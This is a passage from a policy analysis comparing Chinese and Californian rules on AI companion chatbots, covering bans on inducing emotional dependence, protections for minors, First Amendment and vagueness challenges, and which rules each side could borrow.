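The account fits the rules for adults well. New York's companion law offers no further protection to a woman who knows that her AI boyfriend is software and still gives up her friends for him. In China, a regulator could ask whether the provider induced her dependence, and Article 13 would require the provider to call her emergency contact if her life were in danger.

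Xin's account doesn't fit the rules for minors well. A ban on flattering a child or simulating love has little to do with informed choice. It builds a view of healthy childhood into the product, much as Article 14 does. Xin couldn't have considered Adam's Law, which came later, but even SB 243 restricted sexual content for known minors.

The Chinese rules have also changed. Xin's evidence for China's approach included the human takeover in a crisis, the ban on imitating older users' relatives and the requirement of consent before training on any chat. The final text dropped the takeover and the ban, and narrowed the consent requirement. Much of what remains is also procedural, including AI notices, time reminders and filings.

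The history of California's SB 243 poses a deeper problem for the theory. An early version would have stopped chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Xin describes the version introduced in January 2025 as protecting minors, while a later analysis by the California Legislature refers simply to "users". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Industry groups opposed a requirement for outside audits. Legislators removed both the limits on encouraging use and the audit requirement before the bill passed.

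Californian legislators had thus considered regulating design and then decided against it. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children that year (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). A year later, audits and limits on encouraging reliance reappeared in Adam's Law, but only for children. The Senate had passed its version of the bill by 39 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

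Lobbying and constitutional law explain this sequence better than a settled American belief in rational users does. In their July report, Xin and colleagues similarly trace the focus on minors to free speech doctrine and industry pressure. Xin's contrast describes well what the two systems offered adults in 2026, but it explains less well why they offered it.

### The case for learning from China

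Just Security argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a separate risk for people of all ages, ideally in federal law. An AI companion designed to create dependence can do harm through that design even if it never mentions self-harm and always discloses that it is an AI, so a law aimed at dangerous statements will not cover it.

Loneliness also affects adults. Just Security cites a survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year. The publication calls for duties on product design and an authority that can compel changes before harm accumulates. It argues against America copying the Chinese system because the two countries' politics, institutions and speech protections differ too much.

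The British trial of warmer and colder chatbots supports stopping companies from designing chatbots to exploit adults' attachment, but it doesn't support treating every strong attachment as harmful.

### The objections

Free speech is the largest legal obstacle to similar rules in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show users. No court has settled whether a chatbot's own replies are also protected, and the judge in the Character.AI case declined to assume that they are. A rule on how affectionate a companion may be would regulate its words directly, so companies would challenge it. Adam's Law could face the same challenge over its provisions on flattery and romance, though there the state could cite its interest in protecting children.

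Courts have been more receptive to rules on how a product works. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely upheld California's limits on addictive social media feeds for minors, treating them as design restrictions that applied regardless of content. Requirements for time reminders and a working exit are easier to defend on that basis than a ban on excessive sympathy.

Adult autonomy is a serious objection to taking AI companions away. Xin and colleagues warn that heavy intervention could eliminate lawful services that help some people, and Xin accepts that China has yet to find the right balance between protection and self-determination. Xin also concedes that people's values differ, which makes it harder to decide whose values a companion should embody. A man who prefers his AI girlfriend to dating isn't a victim just because his neighbours may dislike his choice. The objection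 is much weaker against a rule that lets him leave a conversation when he wants to.

**Vague standards** are a problem in both systems. The Measures don't define when catering becomes excessive, and "disproportionate" flattery in Adam's Law isn't much clearer. In March 2026 the same appeals court kept a block on parts of another Californian law for children because its restrictions on data use and "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) were probably too vague. It had earlier rejected a similar complaint about the term "addictive feed". A general American ban on "inducing dependence" would probably be blocked as too vague unless legislators named the designs it covered.

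**Political control** is the objection that Just Security's proposal answers least fully. The Measures put the ban on inducing dependence in the same article as bans on historical nihilism and harm to national honour, and the same regulators enforce all of them. Legislators elsewhere can copy the ban on inducing dependence without the others, but the enforcement powers are harder to separate. An office that can inspect intimate chats and remove apps to prevent dependence could also use those powers against opinions. Independent courts and auditors would reduce that danger, and so would inspections that use simulated users instead of real conversations.

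### What each side could copy

Some differences come from the countries' institutions. In China, five government bodies could issue national rules without a vote in the legislature, while American states have to pass statutes that can withstand legal challenges. China's identity numbers make real-name checks possible. The Measures contain no counterpart to America's juries and large damages.

Other rules would be easy to adopt elsewhere. Article 19 is the best candidate for American states, because it protects adults and covers one identifiable act without restricting the rest of the conversation. Xin and colleagues also recommend starting with narrow rules of this kind, including limits on how an AI may try to keep a user who wants to leave. The two-hour reminder would be just as easy to adopt, though its benefit for companion users is unproven. European regulators could publish guidance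 on when an AI companion's emotional pressure amounts to banned manipulation, without waiting for a new law.

China could borrow from California in return. Under Adam's Law, companies take a user's age range from the phone's operating system or app store, or give every user the protections for children, so each app doesn't have to collect identity numbers. Independent audits would check what providers now report about themselves. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. Chinese regulators could publish the same figures for Maoxiang and Xingye without revealing any chats.
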